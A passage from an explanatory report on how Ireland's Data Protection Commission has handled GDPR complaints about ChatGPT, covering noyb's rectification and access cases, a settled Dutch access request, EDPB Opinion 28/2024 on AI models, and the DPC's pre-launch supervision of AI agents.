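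A filter does not change the model or its training data, so if the error came from a false web page in that data, OpenAI would still hold the false information. A filter on a name can also affect other people with the same name. People who ask for a correction usually want ChatGPT to give the right answer, so a block can leave them worse off. A researcher or politician might lose all mention of their work because of one wrong date. Olejnik, in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, called the attempt to comply by blocking "an obvious misunderstanding".

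A complete block might be more useful to Holmen than a correction because he has no public career, although noyb asked for accurate results. But rectification and erasure are separate rights, and nothing in the GDPR lets a company choose the one it finds easier. Blocking is therefore better understood as a way to limit harm while OpenAI looks for a way to correct the output. The DPC has not yet decided whether OpenAI may rely on blocking alone if correction proves impossible.

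A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a weaker answer, because it does not show users which sentence is false or correct what they have read about someone else. The taskforce had already found warnings insufficient when noyb filed the Norwegian complaint, although its view does not bind the DPC.

Web search is a more substantial change. By the time noyb complained about the answer to Holmen, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that could search the internet, and noyb conceded that this version was less likely to repeat the story. Search gives the model current text, and users may be able to check the sources. It probably helps most with people who have reliable information about them online. If the web contains little about someone, the model may still have to rely on what it learned in training, and it can also repeat errors from the web pages it finds.

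Such changes can count as reasonable steps for the future, but they do not show whether OpenAI had done enough before. Regulators also risk spending years on models that OpenAI has already replaced. The Canadian commissioners examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when they began in 2023, and reported in May 2026. OpenAI told them about new measures it had applied only to later models.

noyb also objects that the original conversation with Holmen still exists. Deleting it would be simple, but would not show whether the model could generate the story again. In the Austrian case, web search does not address the access request at all, because Schrems also wants to know what data about him OpenAI already holds and where it came from.

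## What the Irish regulator has done

Since becoming lead authority, the DPC has received several files on ChatGPT, including the complaints from Austria and Norway. It has recorded another complaint, from the Netherlands, as settled. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of a DPC inquiry into OpenAI or a decision against it. The DPC has been more visible as an adviser, having reviewed one of OpenAI's products before its European launch.

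### The files in Dublin

At least four files have reached the DPC since 15 February 2024:

- a Dutch complaint about OpenAI's answer to an access request, which arrived on 2 April 2024
- noyb's Austrian complaint about a wrong date of birth, which arrived between September 2024 and January 2025
- the Garante's file on continuing infringements, including the legal basis for training (the Garante announced in December 2024 that it had sent this)
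- noyb's Norwegian complaint about the false murder conviction, which the DPC had taken over by 30 June 2025.

According to the Rome judgment, other national authorities also sent their files on ChatGPT to Dublin. The DPC does not appear to have published anything about those files. Olejnik's complaint may be among them, but neither the Polish authority nor the DPC seems to have announced a transfer.

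The Data Protection Commission (DPC) can open a formal inquiry under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, either in response to a complaint or on its own initiative, to establish whether a company has broken the law. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPC had 87 inquiries on hand at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. The new inquiries it announced that year concerned TikTok, X and an Irish children's hospital. An inquiry into a single complaint about OpenAI could be under way without a public announcement.

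The DPC has opened inquiries into other AI developers. In September 2024, it began to examine whether Google should have assessed the risks to people before using their data to develop its language model PaLM 2 (Ní Aodha, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Google's AI model*). In April 2025, it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models. In February 2026, it opened another after Grok had apparently generated sexualised images of real people, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

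Others have raised similar questions about OpenAI. Olejnik asked to see its risk assessment, and the Garante wanted the DPC to look at OpenAI's legal basis for training. The DPC does not appear to have explained why it has not opened an inquiry. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained its early models before it had an establishment in Ireland, and lawyers disagree about whether the DPC can penalise conduct from that time. But this would not explain why the DPC has not opened an inquiry into the models OpenAI has trained since.

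The European Commission also supervises ChatGPT, as a designated search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The DPC has some functions under the AI Act, but Ireland has yet to pass legislation on its supervision and enforcement powers, according to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*. For someone who wants OpenAI to disclose or correct their personal data, the GDPR remains the relevant law and the DPC the lead authority.

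### A Dutch request for access

The Dutch case is the only complaint about OpenAI for which the DPC has published an outcome. On 17 June 2023, the complainant asked OpenAI five questions about their data. They were dissatisfied with the answer and complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October. The DPC received the file six months later and wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024. OpenAI sent the complainant a fuller answer on 16 October and a further letter on 4 November.

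| What the complainant asked for | What OpenAI answered, according to the DPC's record |
|---|---|
| The categories of data it had processed about them | It confirmed the categories |
| A copy of all their data used to train any model, and the legal ground | It provided a copy of the data it held and information about training, and later searched the training data for their email address and found nothing. The record mentions no legal ground |
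| The names of third parties that had received their data | It confirmed with whom it had shared the data |
| The names of third parties that had supplied their data | It said it used information publicly available on the internet |
| Whether any of its processing fell under Article 22, on automated decisions | The record mentions no answer |

The complainant replied to the October letter the next day, still dissatisfied because OpenAI's system did not make their data easily accessible. They also raised their right to object to the use of their data for training, including data about them that search engines could find.

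OpenAI said in its November letter that it could search its training data only for verified identifiers such as an email address, because it does not index the data by person. In response to the objection, it promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

This promise does not change models that OpenAI has already trained. A filter that looks for an email address would miss web pages that discuss the person without giving the address. OpenAI could perhaps have searched for the complainant's name together with other details, but a common name would produce many false matches.

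Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller does not have to answer an access request if it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that makes this possible. This exemption may apply to OpenAI's training data, but the DPC did not decide whether it does, because it treated the complaint as settled.

Irish law requires the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to consider first whether the parties to a complaint are likely to reach an amicable resolution. The DPC considered this complaint particularly suitable because it was a dispute between a consumer and a service provider, with an "obvious solution" if the company cooperated. After OpenAI's second letter, the DPC asked the complainant to respond by a set date if they were not satisfied. The complainant did not respond, so the DPC deemed the complaint resolved "in full" and therefore withdrawn.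 It informed the Dutch authority on 1 April 2025 and signed the record on 9 May.

The complainant stopped writing, which could mean that they accepted the second letter or that they had given up after almost two years. They had rejected OpenAI's previous answer within a day, and two of their original questions have no recorded answer. The DPC gave them a chance to object and could not reasonably keep the file open indefinitely without a reply. If they disagreed with the DPC's handling, they could apply to the Irish High Court for judicial review, but that is a lot to expect of a Dutch consumer.

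The two regulators accounted for most of the delay. The Dutch authority had the file for almost six months, and the DPC had it for nearly six more before writing to OpenAI, which replied in three weeks. After OpenAI's last letter, the DPC took another five months to tell the Dutch authority that it considered the matter settled.

The case also has some bearing on the dispute over conduct before February 2024. The DPC named OpenAI Ireland as the respondent to a complaint about an access request from June 2023, when the US company still provided ChatGPT, so it evidently did not consider the date an obstacle to handling the complaint. This is only weak evidence that the DPC could impose a fine for earlier conduct, because OpenAI cooperated and arguably still owed the complainant a full answer in 2024.

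### The prospects of the pending complaints

Cross-border complaints to the DPC usually end in settlement. In 2025, the DPC concluded 208 such complaints and notified the other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions. It received 315 new complaints as lead authority, so its backlog grew. Since 2018, it has concluded 1,519 of 1,927 such complaints, or 79%.

noyb is unlikely to let its complaints lapse through silence, since it already objected to a settlement in Austria. If the parties do not settle, the DPC will have to prepare a decision under the Article 60 procedure. The decision might not include a fine. In 2025, the DPC ended cases against Patreon and Yahoo with reprimands, which are formal findings that a company broke the law.

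In the annual report, the DPC also gives general guidance on correcting data, though it did not write this guidance with chatbots in mind. It distinguishes opinions, which people usually cannot have corrected, from matters of fact, which can be proven true or false. A date of birth and a murder conviction are matters of fact. If an organisation cannot correct an error directly, it may sometimes add a supplementary statement clarifying the error.

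A supplementary statement might give OpenAI an alternative to blocking a person's name. For example, the company could give ChatGPT Schrems's correct date of birth whenever someone asks about him. But a supplementary statement normally appears beside the error in a file, where readers see both. A chatbot has no such file, so the correction would help only if the model reliably used it.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

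The DPC asked the EDPB in September 2024 for an opinion on AI models, so that the national authorities would have a common position. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. The opinion addresses three questions and makes no findings about OpenAI or any other company.

The DPC first asked the EDPB whether a trained model still contains personal data. The EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it or obtain it by asking the model questions. Authorities have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and examine the developer's documentation. The EDPB did not accept, as a general rule, the argument that a model contains no personal data because it consists only of numerical parameters. If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model itself as well as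 to the text used to train it.

The second subject was legitimate interest, the legal basis on which OpenAI relies. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can in principle justify both developing and using an AI model, and it expanded on the three conditions its ChatGPT taskforce had named. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real, and developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify. The company must also need the personal data, which it does not if it has a less intrusive way to achieve its purpose. Finally, the balance between the company's interest and people's rights depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, and on safeguards such as an easy way to object before training begins.

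According to the EDPB, if a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may also make its later use unlawful, depending on the circumstances. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. Authorities can impose fines or order changes, and in serious cases they can order the company to delete the training data or the model.

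The opinion therefore gives the DPC a method for deciding the question the Garante sent it, but the DPC would still have to examine what data OpenAI needed, what people could expect and which safeguards OpenAI had at the time. If the DPC found the training unlawful and ordered OpenAI to delete a model, this could cost the company far more than the Italian fine. The DPC would also have to show that such a severe measure was proportionate.

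### Advice before launch

Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) public record on AI is what it calls supervision. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on this work between 2021 and 2025, describes supervision as voluntary engagement in which the DPC tries to influence a product before the company starts processing data with it. A company typically presents its plans and risk assessment, and the DPC makes recommendations.

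An inquiry examines whether a company has broken the law and can lead to a fine. Supervision produces neither a finding of infringement nor a ruling that the product is lawful. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran described this as "engagement not endorsement" in its *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. Supervision also produces no draft decision, so the other European authorities cannot formally object under Article 60, although the DPC can consult them.

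The Data Protection Commission (2026) said it had dealt with companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on about 180 AI products and services in those five years. AI accounted for a quarter of its engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Transparency was a frequent problem and was involved in 72% of supervision decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

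The engagement is voluntary, but the DPC sometimes starts it. The DPC conducted 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies. It initiated 57% of these, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

OpenAI went through the process with ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out tasks for users, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. It told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch the feature in the EU. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's data protection impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the feature, including the safeguards. It concluded that OpenAI needed to explain the feature better to users.

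OpenAI then revised the safety and privacy section of its help article and linked to it from the screens that introduce ChatGPT Agent. It also added a warning there that users should monitor the agent, since it can act for them with considerable authority. The feature launched in the EU in July 2025.

The changes the DPC reported all concern information for users. This may be because the demonstration satisfied the DPC that the other safeguards worked, but the DPC did not publish its assessment. Supervision led to more substantial changes at other companies. LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it planned to use for training and took measures to exclude users under 18. Meta paused its training plans in June 2024 at the DPC's request and later improved its objection form and filters. The DPC stressed that it had not approved either company's training or found it compliant with the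 GDPR.

### Agents and private messages

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) returned to AI agents in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026. For several weeks it had been talking to global technology companies about agents that users can connect to their email and messaging accounts. Several of the companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained this way, but had now given the DPC "clear commitments" not to do so.

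The DPC said outright that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, whereas it usually recommends improvements without ruling on a company's plans. It was especially concerned about people who write to someone who uses an AI agent. They probably do not know that the agent can read their messages, and they have not agreed to it. The changes to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would not have helped these people, because OpenAI addressed its new notices to its users.

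The DPC also warned companies not to train on specially protected data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the law. Only some of the companies had given commitments on this, and discussions were continuing.

The statement names no company, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* describes the companies as unnamed. OpenAI offers an agent and the DPC is its lead authority, so it may have taken part in the talks. But there is no public basis for saying that it planned to train on private messages or promised not to. Because users cannot tell which companies made the commitments, the commitments are hard to check from outside.

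### Slow cases and early intervention

When OpenAI announced its move to Dublin, IT Pro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described it as an attempt to reduce friction with Europe's regulators. The public record since then gives critics some support. Nearly three years after the DPC became lead authority, it has not published a finding on whether OpenAI may train on personal data or has done enough about false statements.

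The DPC can be very slow even after it opens an inquiry. In November, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million in an inquiry it began in January 2020.

The DPC does punish large companies. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530 million on TikTok in 2025 for transferring Europeans' data to China. In June 2026, the Irish High Court upheld the findings of infringement against TikTok but left the amount of the fine for a later judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and had 295 staff at the end of the year. It attributed some of the extra volume and complexity to people using AI tools to write their complaints.

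The DPC argues that early engagement is the most effective way to protect people as new technology develops, which is plausible for new products. If a company drops a plan to train on private messages, those messages never enter the model, whereas a fine several years after training would not remove them. Meta also paused before it had trained on Europeans' posts, when changing its plan was still relatively easy.

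Supervision depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. TikTok told the DPC during a formal inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data in China, and later admitted that some had been stored there. An authority that relies on a voluntary demonstration may be even less likely to discover such an error. Early advice also comes too late for ChatGPT's original training and cannot settle complaints such as Holmen's. To address either, the DPC needs to establish what OpenAI did and decide whether it was lawful.

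New EU procedural rules, Regulation 2025/2518, should make such decisions faster. They generally give a lead authority 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months. The rules apply only from April 2027, so they do not yet bind the DPC. Both noyb complaints have already been with the DPC for more than 15 months.
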